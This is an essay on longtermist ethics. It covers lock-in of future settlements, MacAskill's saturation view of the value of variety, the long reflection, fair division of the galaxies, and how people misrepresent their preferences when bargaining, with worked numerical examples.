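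Hanson also doubts that people are good at long-term plans. He reports that 8% of the world's production goes to projects that cost more than a billion dollars each, and that these usually take longer, cost more and deliver less than planned. Most institutions don't seem to take a long view either. Investment returns have long exceeded the rate of economic growth, so a patient organisation could save and buy future influence cheaply, but few do. Religions and ideologies are a partial exception, because they put great effort into teaching the young and winning converts.

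Hanson considers a genetic explanation for impatience. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so evolution may have led people to value benefits to the next generation about half as much as benefits to themselves. If a generation lasts 30 years, this is a discount of about 2.3% a year. A commenter replied that ageing explains impatience better, since people have less reason to save for a self who will be old. Hanson leans towards the view that cultures have not yet found good general methods of planning far ahead.

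His doubts are reasons to lower both *p* and *q* in the inequality. Rivals will resist anyone who tries to impose an ideal, and an agreement among many groups that has to last for millions of years is a very large and slow project. Hanson suggests joining a powerful alliance and helping it in ways that also help the world. Its members will then give support and trust that an outsider would not get. Much of the work will serve the alliance's values, however, so this is also a kind of compromise.

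A world government or a treaty that covered everyone could restrain destructive competition. It would have to control how fast groups grow as well as whether they fight, and a group that escaped its control could outgrow the rest. It would need more power to prevent this more reliably.

### Settlements that last too long

MacAskill thinks past plans are a poor guide to how long future ones could last. Past planners died, and they couldn't control their successors' values or build institutions that reliably pursued the planners' goals. Technology might remove all three limits. People could live indefinitely, design children or artificial minds that share their values, and leave an AGI to enforce their rules.

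A regime could make its control permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a constant 10% chance of falling in each period has about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty periods, but if the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

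The same arithmetic applies to a peaceful compromise. Groups may agree on minimal rules and give a common institution the power to enforce them, and that institution may slowly expand its powers. They may also raise later generations to approve of the result, so that nobody wants to change it. A settlement with 30% of the best feasible value could then last as long as one with 90%.

Making an agreement more reliable can therefore reduce its expected value. In the opening example, a permanent settlement with a value of 0.3 and an 80% chance of holding was worth 0.24. Suppose a revisable settlement has only a 60% chance of holding, but if it holds, it has a 50% chance of improving to 0.8 and otherwise stays at 0.3. Ignoring the period before any improvement, it is worth 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. If the chance of improvement were only 10%, it would be worth 0.21, less than the permanent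 settlement.

MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A treaty could expire on a fixed date unless the parties renewed it, and the AGI enforcing it could be built to stop on that date. This would give the parties peace without binding their descendants forever. But a group that expected to be weaker when the treaty expired would have reason to fight or demand an extension beforehand, while a group that expected to be stronger would wait.

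## The case for keeping many ways of life and many options

A treaty that expires leaves later generations free to choose differently. People often call this freedom pluralism, but they also use the word for two other ideas. One is that variety is good in itself, so a universe of identical perfect lives would lack something. The other is that people with different values have claims on the future, however much honouring them reduces total value. A future can satisfy some of these ideas without satisfying all of them. A planner could fill the galaxies with varied lives without consulting anyone, and free people with every option open could all choose the same life.

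### Variety as a good in itself

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Tarsney, MacAskill compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that hardly resemble one another. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite because they accept two principles:

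- *Pareto*: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one of them while nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose we raise everyone in Variety to the wellbeing level of the best-off person. By Pareto, this improves the world. The improved world has the same wellbeing levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by restricting both principles to comparisons between worlds with the same mix of lives.

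People could face this choice if they learn to create digital minds. On most theories that rank worlds by wellbeing alone, the best future would then consist of copies of whichever digital mind produces wellbeing most efficiently.

MacAskill's main argument for variety starts from what people would want in a single, extraordinarily long life. He expects that most would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if the repetition never bored them. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, the same preference should apply across lives. He also suggests that each further replica of Michelangelo's *David* adds less value.

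Paolo Lammens argued in a comment on MacAskill's forum post about the view that this counts variety twice. People enjoy variety, so a lack of it normally lowers their wellbeing. But the example stipulates that everyone in Homogeneity is at least as well off as anyone in Variety, which already accounts for any harm from sameness. Lammens thinks we can't really imagine a pleasure that never fades, so we assume boredom without noticing. This is hard to settle because nobody has had such an experience.

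### What saturates

In MacAskill's theory, all possible kinds of experience form a landscape, with similar kinds close together. A happy experience adds to the intensity at its own point and, to a lesser extent, at nearby points. As the intensity in a region rises, the value the region contributes grows by smaller and smaller amounts towards a ceiling. This ceiling applies only to the region's contribution, so a blissful life is just as good for the person living it however many others resemble it.

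The appendix to the Forethought draft gives the value of a world as

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*).

Here *s* is a kind of experience, and μ measures how much of the landscape each group of kinds takes up. *I*⁺(*s*) is the positive wellbeing at or near *s*, and *I*⁻(*s*) is the negative wellbeing there. φ rises from 0 towards 1 and never gets steeper. *C*(*s*) is the ceiling for each kind. Because the ceilings have a finite total, the value of the whole world is limited.

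For a small example, suppose there are ten kinds of experience, too different to affect one another. Each has a ceiling of 1, and φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). A civilisation has 90 units of resources, and each unit produces either one unit of wellbeing of the best kind or half a unit of any other kind:

| Use of resources | Total wellbeing | Value on the saturation view (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| All on the best kind | 90 | 0.99 |
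| Split equally between the best kind and one other | 67.5 | 1.94 |
| Split equally among all ten kinds | 49.5 | 8.26 |

A total utilitarian would choose the first row, and someone who accepts the saturation view would choose the last, even though it has just over half the wellbeing of the first.

This curve bends early to keep the numbers small. MacAskill prefers one that stays almost straight until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. In reply to comments on the draft, he says that on that curve a second copy of a blissful life would add almost as much value as the first.

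### What the view gains and what it costs

The limit on value lets the view avoid fanaticism. When each trade in a series multiplies a prize but slightly lowers its probability, a person can stop trading once a larger prize would only add more of what already exists in abundance.

The view can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent lives. In a nine-cell model in the Forethought draft, barely good experiences can add value to only one cell, so their total value stays below 1 however many there are. Copies of a single excellent life stay below 6, while varied excellent lives can approach 9.

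The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only because MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape. Lammens objects that dull lives might come in more varieties than wonderful ones. MacAskill replies that a bike ride can be barely enjoyable but a creative insight can't. He also acknowledges that he shapes the landscape partly to fit his considered judgements. That is a legitimate method in ethics, but it means that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence for the view.

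MacAskill considers suffering the most serious problem for this view. Once the world contains enough of one kind of torment, adding more barely lowers the world's value. It could then be better to add a trillion units of torment and one trivial new pleasure than to do nothing, as on other views that limit how much bad things can count and sum them separately from good things. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gives a similar case, in which people go from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person can eat a sweet.

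Removing the limit on bads would solve this, but then a tiny chance of even more suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill points out that any view that sets a lower limit on value and maximises expected value faces a problem like the first one. He would set the limit so low that the problem arises only with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers. Tobias Häberli, another commenter on MacAskill's post, replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also requires enormous numbers, so people who count avoiding it in a view's favour can't dismiss that view's problems because they involve large numbers.

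Häberli mainly objects that this view makes the value of a life depend on strangers. A woman's deeply happy life would add almost nothing to the world if distant aliens had already had many experiences like hers, and she could never find this out. MacAskill replies that strangers affect the value of a life only if their experiences are similar, and that it seems natural to care whether a society has already existed trillions of times.

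A crowded universe creates a further difficulty. Suppose aliens have already produced 1,000 units of each of the ten kinds of experience in the table. Every curve is then almost straight over the small range that humanity can affect. Putting all 90 units into the best kind adds about 0.000082, while spreading them evenly adds about 0.000049, so humanity again does best by copying one life. If the universe is infinite and every region is already full, nothing humanity does can improve it. MacAskill accepts that this may be our situation and leans towards letting extra happiness count by an infinitely small amount that breaks ties.

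### Whether the view rescues moderate futures

MacAskill concludes that a theory which values variety counts against common-sense utopia, even though that utopia has many groups and cultures. A future could contain only joyful and highly diverse lives and still achieve a small fraction of the possible value, because all of those lives might be recognisably human. Minds unlike ours might have experiences that cover far more of the landscape. If human-like experience makes up two of the ten kinds in the table, a human-like future cannot exceed 20% of the limit, however many people it has and however happy they are.

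That percentage depends on how much of the landscape human-like experience occupies, and there is no independent way to measure this. If someone thinks human love, humour and discovery should count for 60% of the total, a large and varied human civilisation could be mostly great, but a small one might still fall short because MacAskill's preferred curve is almost straight at first, so scale still matters.

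The saturation view rates cooperative futures more highly than a linear view does. Suppose ten groups divide the 90 units equally and each devotes its share to a different kind of experience. Together they reach 8.26, the same as a planner who wanted variety. On a linear view that favoured one group's aim, that group's share would produce only a tenth of the value it could have achieved with all 90 units. But if everyone discovers the same best life and wants to live it, the result is an unplanned monoculture. MacAskill therefore describes variety as a moral public good, which people might agree to contribute to jointly. The saturation view also sets a demanding target, but people with different values could approach it without first agreeing on what is best.

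In *Optimization and its Discontents*, the Cosmos Institute, which supports philosophers who build technology, rejects the idea of a target. It argues that variety matters because it helps people discover what is worth wanting. It cites John Stuart Mill's view that a society needs "experiments in living", since nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them. On this account, MacAskill can't map valuable experiences now, because the people who would discover many of them haven't lived yet. But the institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it still needs a way to compare them. Its argument is a better reason to delay the final choice than to never make one.

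### Waiting until people know more

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be before committing itself. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines a *viatopia* as a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection is one form it could take. He compares aiming for viatopia to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, which makes sense even before you know which way to go.

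A utopian planner chooses an ideal society and works towards it. MacAskill thinks this approach has a bad record, because each generation's ideal society has horrified later generations. The opposite approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill objects that it gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the development of superintelligent AI. People would have to decide, for example, whether to hurry towards cures for disease or slow down to become wiser and safer.

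Viatopia also requires more than survival. A world dictatorship could keep humanity alive for billions of years without ever letting it change course. MacAskill's provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to trade and avoid war. He also includes conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as open options, people who want to reflect on their values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. In an interview with Wiblin, he compared the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which established a process for making decisions rather than a particular outcome.

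The benefit of waiting depends on three things. People have to learn something, still be able to act on it, and want to. Suppose a society must choose between two futures that seem equally likely to be best. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.2, so choosing now has an expected value of 0.6. If the society waits, let *l* be the chance that people learn which is right, *m* the chance that they want to act on it, and *a* the chance that they are still able to choose. If they can choose but haven't learnt, or don't care, they do no better than today. If they can't choose, they are stuck with the interim society, which is worth 0.3. Treating the three chances as independent, waiting is worth

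*a* × (0.6 + 0.4 × *l* × *m*) + (1 − *a*) × 0.3.

| Chance of learning | Chance of wanting to act | Chance of being able to choose | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.58 |

If any one of the three is weak, waiting is worse than choosing now. The doubts about whether reflection leads people to the same view, and whether they would act on it, therefore also count against the long reflection.

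The last row illustrates the danger that a temporary society becomes permanent. A long reflection needs an authority strong enough to stop anyone from settling the galaxies early. The officials running the reflection would decide when it was over, and they might never be satisfied. MacAskill wants a viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn and its options to remain open, but protections against a dictator can also block reform. A dictator who never has to hear opposing arguments would be a poor guardian of a long reflection, but a wide coalition may struggle more to stop some members from leaving early.

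Delay has other drawbacks, though the loss of galaxies is probably one of the smaller ones. If Bostrom is right that a one-point cut in existential risk is worth more than ten million years of delay, ten thousand years of reflection would lose less value than a rise of 0.001 percentage points in that risk. The reflection would have to be extremely safe, because a 0.01% chance of disaster each year adds up to about a 63% chance over ten thousand years. People alive today would also lose out if a pause held back cures that could have saved them, and someone who gives their interests special weight may not think a wiser decision centuries later makes up for that.

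### Why a linear view need not favour hedging

Keeping options open differs from *hedging*, which means dividing resources among several possible goods in case some turn out to be worthless. Hedging appeals only to those who dislike risk, though many people find it obviously sensible.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that knowledge is what matters and a 40% chance that pleasure is, and that resources spent on the wrong one are wasted. A civilisation that divides its galaxies equally between the two is certain to get half of the attainable value. If it spends everything on knowledge, it has a 60% chance of getting all of the value and a 40% chance of getting none, so it gets 60% in expectation. On a linear view without risk aversion, the gamble is better. At even odds the two plans are equally good, just as the AI in MacAskill's example, which values money linearly, would be indifferent between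 a million dollars and an even chance of two million.

Hedging is better than gambling if each additional unit of resources adds less value than the last. If value is the square root of the share of galaxies put to the right use, the equal division is certain to yield √0.5, or about 0.71, while the gamble is still worth 0.6.

Learning helps on the linear view too. If the civilisation could find out for certain whether knowledge or pleasure matters, the expected value of its future would be 1 instead of 0.6. A person with a linear view therefore has good reason to support a long reflection, but she may want to end it by devoting every galaxy to whatever is most likely to matter.

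### Claims that don't depend on total value

The people who would lose that gamble might object that the galaxies weren't hers to stake. Carlsmith develops this kind of objection in *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to the paperclip-making AI. He points out that a total utilitarian with enough power would have the same reason as Clippy to kill everyone, since the atoms in their bodies could produce more pleasure in some other form. He thinks decent people differ from Clippy both in how they prefer to use matter and in giving some weight to what others want, simply because others want it.

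He illustrates this with an imaginary group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and spend their money filling their homes and warehouses with them. A liberal society has no more reason to object to them than to stamp collectors. The group gradually becomes the most powerful by entirely fair means. Everyone else keeps their rights and has ample space and wealth, but most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips.

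Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it sharply from murder or conquest because nobody owns the distant galaxies. Other groups may compete with the paperclip lovers for empty territory, as two countries might race to settle an uninhabited island, but may not attack them as they would an invader. If differences in values were enough to justify force, people would have to fight constantly or all come to want the same things. His tolerance doesn't extend to anyone who tortures or enslaves others, even on their own property.

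The optimiser can reply by estimating how many lives would be forgone. Suppose respecting everyone's choices leaves just 1% of the 10²² reachable stars without happy inhabitants, and each star could support ten billion people. There would then be 10³⁰ fewer happy people at any one time, more than 10²⁰ for each person alive today. It seems strange to call this fair when the people who would have lived had no say.

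Carlsmith's defender can answer, as on a rights-based view, that failing to create someone wrongs nobody. The optimiser can accept this and still think the empty stars are a terrible loss. But their disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the optimiser loses almost nothing by protecting people's lives and homes, as in the deal that leaves the Milky Way to people who want little. She loses a great deal only if fairness also gives everyone an equal say over galaxies nobody has reached, which Carlsmith's argument about boundaries supports less strongly.

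Yudkowsky has supported an equal say of this kind in his proposal for *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a powerful AI would do what all living humans would want if they were better informed and more reflective, as far as those wishes agreed. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone, not just the programmers, were fairness, "not being a jerk" and acting as you would want others to act in your place. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would apply to AI systems with interests of their own, if people already shared the world with them. Nate Soares, who also writes about AI risk, similarly advises in the title of his essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that people in a position to shape everything should not impose their own values on it.

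An optimiser who had gained control would object that by sharing she could lose nearly everything. If a hundred groups share the galaxies equally, and each values resources linearly, she gets 1% of what she could have had. But before anyone knew who would gain control, a guaranteed 1% was worth as much to each group as a 1% chance of everything, and any gains from trade or from avoiding a fight made sharing the better option. The optimiser therefore has a case for taking everything only once she knows she has won. This is a good reason to agree on a sharing rule early, though it won't persuade a winner who never agreed to one.

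Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI and cooperation, looks for norms that would be acceptable far beyond humanity. His idea of *Schelling goodness* (2026) builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate can often coordinate by choosing the most obvious option. Critch imagines a vast range of intelligent beings who know only that they all come from successful civilisations. Each must call an act good or bad, and tries to give the same answer as the others. He expects them to say that stealing is bad, because civilisations generally need their members to respect one another's resources.

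Critch presents this as a prediction about answers in a game, not a proof that stealing is bad. The prediction could also be wrong, since a civilisation whose members were all extensions of one central mind might move resources among them freely and have no use for the idea of theft. The optimiser can add that norms which help civilisations grow needn't make their lives good. Even if every civilisation condemned theft, that would settle very little about what to do with a galaxy that nobody owns.

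Bostrom goes further in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He suggests the universe may contain beings far more powerful than humans, such as advanced alien civilisations, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Their shared preferences might amount to norms that humanity and its machines ought to respect, either because the norms have moral authority or because offending such beings would be unwise. He recommends humility towards these beings.

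This depends on such beings existing, agreeing with one another, caring what happens here, and having norms that humans could discover. If each condition has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6%. An optimiser might still obey out of prudence, since losing a few galaxies is better than provoking someone who could take them all. But if the host wanted most of the galaxies left empty, the optimiser would ask why the host's power or numbers gave it the right to decide that, and the threat of punishment alone would not establish that right.

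## How the wish to look cooperative or tough changes choices

Someone who respects other people's norms only because she fears punishment behaves like someone who accepts them, at least until she is strong enough to ignore them. The decent people Carlsmith describes give weight to what others want for its own sake, but a person who only wants to look cooperative will act the same way while others are watching. Negotiators can't see one another's motives, and a settlement about the long-run future may outlast whatever made the parties behave well when they signed it.

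People have reasons both to understate and to overstate what they want. Someone with ambitious or unusual aims may try to sound more moderate than she is so that others will trust her. Someone dividing limited resources with others may try to sound harder to satisfy than he is so that they will offer him more. Optimisers can lose both when they understate their own demands and when easily satisfied people overstate theirs.

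A person may not know whether she is cooperative or only wants to look cooperative. On one evolutionary account, people help others outside their families mostly because a good reputation attracts allies. Since openly calculating helpers look unreliable, people develop real habits of generosity, along with flattering stories about why they have them. Such a person is sincere when she says she cares about the common good, but she may still become less generous when generosity stops benefiting her.

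### Why people profess moderate aims

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons to hide an unusual moral view. Other people may disapprove of it and be less willing to trade or work with anyone who holds it. If a whole group openly holds it, opponents may resort to coercion. A utilitarian who hopes to fill distant galaxies with blissful minds may therefore find it safer to talk about curing diseases, which she also supports.

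The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. On his theory, people weigh the reputation they would gain by conforming against the discomfort of hiding what they think. Speaking out is easier when others have already done so, so a small change can have large effects. Suppose that a hundred people privately favour settling distant galaxies. The first would say so even if nobody else had, the second once one other person had, the third once two others had, and so on, so all hundred end up speaking. If the second person instead needs two others to go first, only the first person ever speaks. An observer would count a hundred supporters in the first case and one in the second, although private opinions are the same in both.

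Professed views can also become real ones. In the nineteenth century, polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church, and the US federal government pressed the Church hard to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation that the Church should prohibit plural marriage, and it did. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the revelation convenient, though Woodruff may have been sincere. Attitudes could have shifted without any adult changing their mind, because children raised under the ban could have learned a different norm than their grandparents did.

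External pressure can spread good views as well as bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and that Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after the Second World War. They suggest that globalisation may have strengthened the incentive to conform, because shared values make trade easier and war less likely. If so, agreement between future societies might be evidence that they want peace rather than that they have reflected well.

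An agreement based on the values the parties profess may give them something none of them wants. Suppose two factions each privately hope to settle distant galaxies, but each expects this to horrify the other, so both say they want only a peaceful life around the Sun. They sign a treaty that bans leaving the solar system. If both have linear views, they have given up nearly all the attainable value, even though neither would have minded the other's real aims. They can correct the mistake only if the treaty allows amendments and somebody admits what they really want. Their grandchildren may defend the treaty sincerely, just as most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy.

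A true moral view may also lose support if the few people who hold it keep quiet, because nobody else hears the arguments for it. But social pressure suppresses bad ideas too. A would-be tyrant who has to profess respect for others will find it harder to recruit followers, and his children may come to sincerely hold the values he only pretended to hold. Social pressure favours views that are already respectable, so it helps only if those views are closer to the truth than the ones it suppresses.

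### Generosity in public and in private

In *Short-sighted greed?*, Sjåstad (2019) tested whether thinking ahead makes people more generous or only more careful about their reputations. In three online experiments, he asked Americans to imagine having $100 and decide how much to give away. He told some to focus on the immediate benefits of their choices and others on the long-run benefits.

In the first experiment, 200 participants read that others would learn their names and see their faces. Those who focused on the future gave 39% more to a stranger and 61% more to a charity. The second experiment, with 410 participants, varied whether the stranger would know who the giver was:

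| | Average gift, present focus | Average gift, future focus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger sees the giver's name and face | $20.34 | $27.67 |
| Giver stays anonymous | $23.65 | $21.00 |

Focusing on the future raised public gifts by 36%. Anonymous gifts fell slightly (second row), but that fall could easily be due to chance. Publicity went with larger gifts only among people who focused on the future. Those who focused on the present gave about $3 less when the stranger would know who they were.

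The third experiment repeated the charity test with 472 participants, and Sjåstad registered his hypotheses in advance. The future-focused group gave $33.01 on average, 40% more than the present-focused group's $23.60. More of them were also willing to volunteer for a day (66% compared with 49%), and they reported more concern for their reputation, averaging 3.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.4. Once Sjåstad controlled for that concern, the remaining effect of future focus on donations was less than a dollar and could have been due to chance. However, all the choices were public, so the experiment didn't repeat the comparison with anonymous giving. Participants also rated their concern after they had chosen, so some may have been explaining a choice they had made for other reasons.

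Sjåstad represents the value of giving *g* dollars as

*V* = *g*(*A* + *L* × *R* − *C*),

where *A* is the pleasure of giving, *C* is its cost, *L* is how much the person thinks about the long run, and *R* is her concern for reputation. If nobody will know what she gave, *R* has nothing to act on and long-run thinking makes no difference. Taken literally, the formula implies that people give everything or nothing, because each dollar counts the same, so it works better as a list of motives than as a prediction of amounts.

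The formula also suggests that the people who care most about the distant future might be the least candid about it, though Sjåstad didn't test this. If other people dislike what someone wants to do with the galaxies, her reputation gives her a reason to sound moderate, and that reason gets stronger the more she thinks about the long run.

These experiments are weak evidence about such choices. The $100 was imaginary, participants earned 50 cents for taking part, and the instruction to think about "the future" referred to the long-run benefits of their own choices rather than the lives of later generations. That instruction may itself have led participants to think about their reputations. Real money might reduce the effect, because generosity would cost them something, while a lasting public role might strengthen it. The results give some reason to doubt that a generous public pledge about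 the future predicts how the person who made it would act unobserved.

### Sacrifices that a pretender would not make

Anyone can promise to share the future, so the promise is poor evidence that the speaker means it. A sacrifice can be better evidence, and economists call one that works in this way a *costly signal*. Suppose that gaining others' trust is worth *T*, and that the sacrifice costs a real cooperator *c* and a pretender *k*. Only the real cooperator will make it when

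*c* < *T* < *k*.

The table applies this condition to some invented costs:

| Sacrifice | Cost to a real cooperator | Cost to a pretender | Who makes it if trust is worth 5 | Who makes it if trust is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | 0 | 0 | both | both |
| Large gift to charity | 4 | 4 | both | both |
| Opening one's plans to rivals | 2 | 10 | real cooperators | both |
| Disarming under inspection | 8 | 20 | neither | real cooperators |

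An expensive gift doesn't show that the giver is cooperative, because someone pretending to be cooperative loses no more by giving it than anyone else does. Opening one's plans to rivals takes fewer resources and is better evidence, since people with something to hide have the most to lose from it. It stops being good evidence when trust becomes valuable enough for a pretender to accept exposure.

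The stakes in a bargain over the galaxies could be so high that few sacrifices would distinguish people who plan to keep the bargain from people who plan to break it. Someone who expects to betray her partners and take 20 billion galaxies would give up a great deal beforehand to win their trust, and that trust may be worth more to her than to someone who plans to keep the bargain. If so, it is harder to find a sacrifice she would refuse to make, because she would have to lose more by it than she would gain from being trusted. The parties would then do better to make betrayal impossible, for instance with the self-enforcing treaties that MacAskill describes, than to look for proof of good character.

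### The charge that longtermists seek power

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. In an online debate in 2023, one supporter worried that people reasonably see longtermists as power-seeking. He thought that when longtermists say "we should try to influence the future", they use "we" to mean everyone, but listeners hear a small group of wealthy and well-educated people announcing that it will take charge.

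Some participants thought the charge was too broad, because a student group that campaigns for drug reform also raises money, recruits students and lobbies governments, as longtermists do. Others answered that longtermists seek an unusual amount of influence for such a small movement, on behalf of aims that most of society doesn't share. One participant suggested distinguishing influence, which works by persuasion, from power, which works by coercion. Another had read many British teenagers' responses to videos about helping future people, and hardly remembered the worry coming up. The students more often objected to putting the future ahead of people who are suffering now. This is weak evidence, because the students were applying for a fellowship and had instructions to concentrate on the main argument.

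Another commenter argued that losing groups have a strong incentive to praise fair procedures, and nobody can know whether they would still respect those procedures after winning. This suspicion applies equally to longtermists who promise to consult everyone and to critics who accuse longtermists of seeking power.

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, argues that the community working to prevent disasters from AI is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. He thinks some of this is unavoidable for anyone who wants to get things done. But he considers this community more power-seeking than most advocacy groups, because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel great urgency and focus on elites. They try to influence governments and the values of AI systems,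 and when giving out jobs and grants they favour people who share their concern.

Ngo argues that people defend themselves against power-seeking by looking at who would gain power rather than at the stated reasons. This is a sensible rule for outsiders, because people often invent justifications for seeking power after deciding to seek it, but it means that sincere people meet much the same resistance as cynical ones. He expects the struggles to grow as more people realise how much power they could gain by controlling AI, and as skilled political operators join in. He warns of a spiral in which people who feel responsible for ensuring a good outcome try to control others, provoke a backlash, grow more worried and seek still more control.

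He recommends informing the public, building mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated, and favouring competent decision-makers over those who already share the community's concerns. A limit on everyone's power comes closest to a costly signal, because people who were planning to take control would lose the most. However, accepting the limit doesn't show whether an optimiser is sincere or selfish. If both kinds value resources linearly, each would lose almost everything they hoped for by giving up power. The limit mainly separates people who want a great deal from people who don't, so an honest optimiser may find it as hard to accept as a dictator would.

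In a later review published with the essay, the reviewer doubts that better conduct would help much. They think any prominent issue in American politics becomes polarised under the present electoral system, whether or not its advocates look legitimate. Advocates would then have to choose between getting enough attention to pass laws and avoiding a partisan fight. This criticism is about how much reputation can achieve, and doesn't settle whether people who avoid concentrating power make better partners.

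### Promoting one's own future while others prevent extinction

The contributor who estimated a 10¹⁵-fold gain from an optimised civilisation concluded that utilitarians should try to make the future utilitarian. He thought preventing extinction was less important if an ordinary human future would follow. A critic replied that this amounted to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The critic argued that because everyone wants to survive, utilitarians who worked only on their own ideal would be free-riding on the people who keep humanity alive. If every religion and ideology did the same, humanity might not survive to realise any of their ideals.

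Suppose there are ten equal groups, and humanity is certain to survive if all of them work on survival. Each group that promotes its own values instead lowers the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. It also gains 0.02 of the value it could get from controlling everything, while the other groups together lose 0.02. Each group starts with a value of 0.1. One group's expected value is then:

| | The others all prevent extinction | The others all promote their own values |
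|---|---|---|
| The group prevents extinction | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| The group promotes its own values | 0.114 | 0.050 |

Each of the ten groups does better by promoting its own values, whatever the others do, but if all ten do this, each gets half of what it could have had.

The person who made the original argument agreed that there might be reasons for moral cooperation and trade. But he thought that utilitarians should still let their own values guide how they cooperate, within constraints, and he doubted that making AI follow its programmers' wishes was the best way to serve those values. This answers part of the objection, because a group can cooperate for its own reasons. In the table, all ten groups have reason to sign an enforceable agreement to prevent extinction. Without an agreement, though, each group should defect by the same reasoning.

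The two sides were closer than they first seemed. Another contributor suggested that the groups could agree to aim for the values people would hold if they were wiser and better informed. The critic accepted this as long as the process could win wide support. He objected only to "jumping straight to the (perceived) conclusion", meaning utilitarianism.

The objection also assumes that most people want to spend much more on preventing extinction. According to a rough estimate in a separate online discussion, Americans act as though preventing one death is worth about $5 million, which implies that they would together pay around $1.5 trillion to reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Governments spend far less, so a group that works to prevent extinction may be serving other people's values as well as its own. But another contributor thought it would be a convenient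 coincidence if one unusual group's priorities were what everybody wanted.

### Why contented people may claim to want more

When people bargain over a share of something, they may gain by seeming harder to satisfy. Suppose two parties divide a stock of galaxies and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One is a moderate who gets a value of √*y* from a share *y*, so each further galaxy matters less to him. The other is an optimiser whose value equals her share, 1 − *y*. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains,

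√*y* × (1 − *y*).

The product is largest at *y* = 1/3, so the moderate gets a third and the optimiser two-thirds. If the moderate convinces the optimiser that his value is also linear, the product becomes *y*(1 − *y*) and he gets half. The bluff raises his actual value from √(1/3), or about 0.58, to √(1/2), or about 0.71.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) established the general result that when two parties bargain over a single divisible good, each does best to claim the least curved value function that others will accept, whatever the other party claims. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that, under Nash's rule, a party does better against an opponent whose value function is more curved, so each party wants its own to look as straight as possible. If nobody would believe a claim to love risk,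 both parties claim linear value functions and divide the good equally.

The optimiser in the example is already linear, so she can't exaggerate any further. But disapproval may push her the other way. If she pretends to have the moderate's square-root values, her share falls:

| | Moderate tells the truth | Moderate claims to be linear |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser tells the truth | optimiser gets 2/3 | optimiser gets 1/2 |
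| Optimiser claims to be moderate | optimiser gets 1/2 | optimiser gets 1/3 |

When each imitates the other, the optimiser gets half of what she would get if both were honest. On a linear view, that also halves the value she can create.

The damage is greater when one party is almost content with very little. Suppose the moderate's real value is *y*^0.01, where *y* is his share of the galaxies, so that 1% of them already gives him 0.95. If both parties are honest, he gets about 1% and the optimiser gets 99%. If he claims that his value is linear in his share, he gets half, which raises his real value only from 0.95 to 0.99 and lowers hers from 0.99 to 0.5.

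When bluffing could make talks break down, moderates with the most modest needs have the least reason to bluff, because they gain so little from it. In the model in Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always brings a greater risk of breakdown. If we add such a risk to the example, the moderate with square-root values gains from bluffing only if it adds less than about an 18% chance of breakdown. The nearly contented moderate gains only if it adds less than about 4%.

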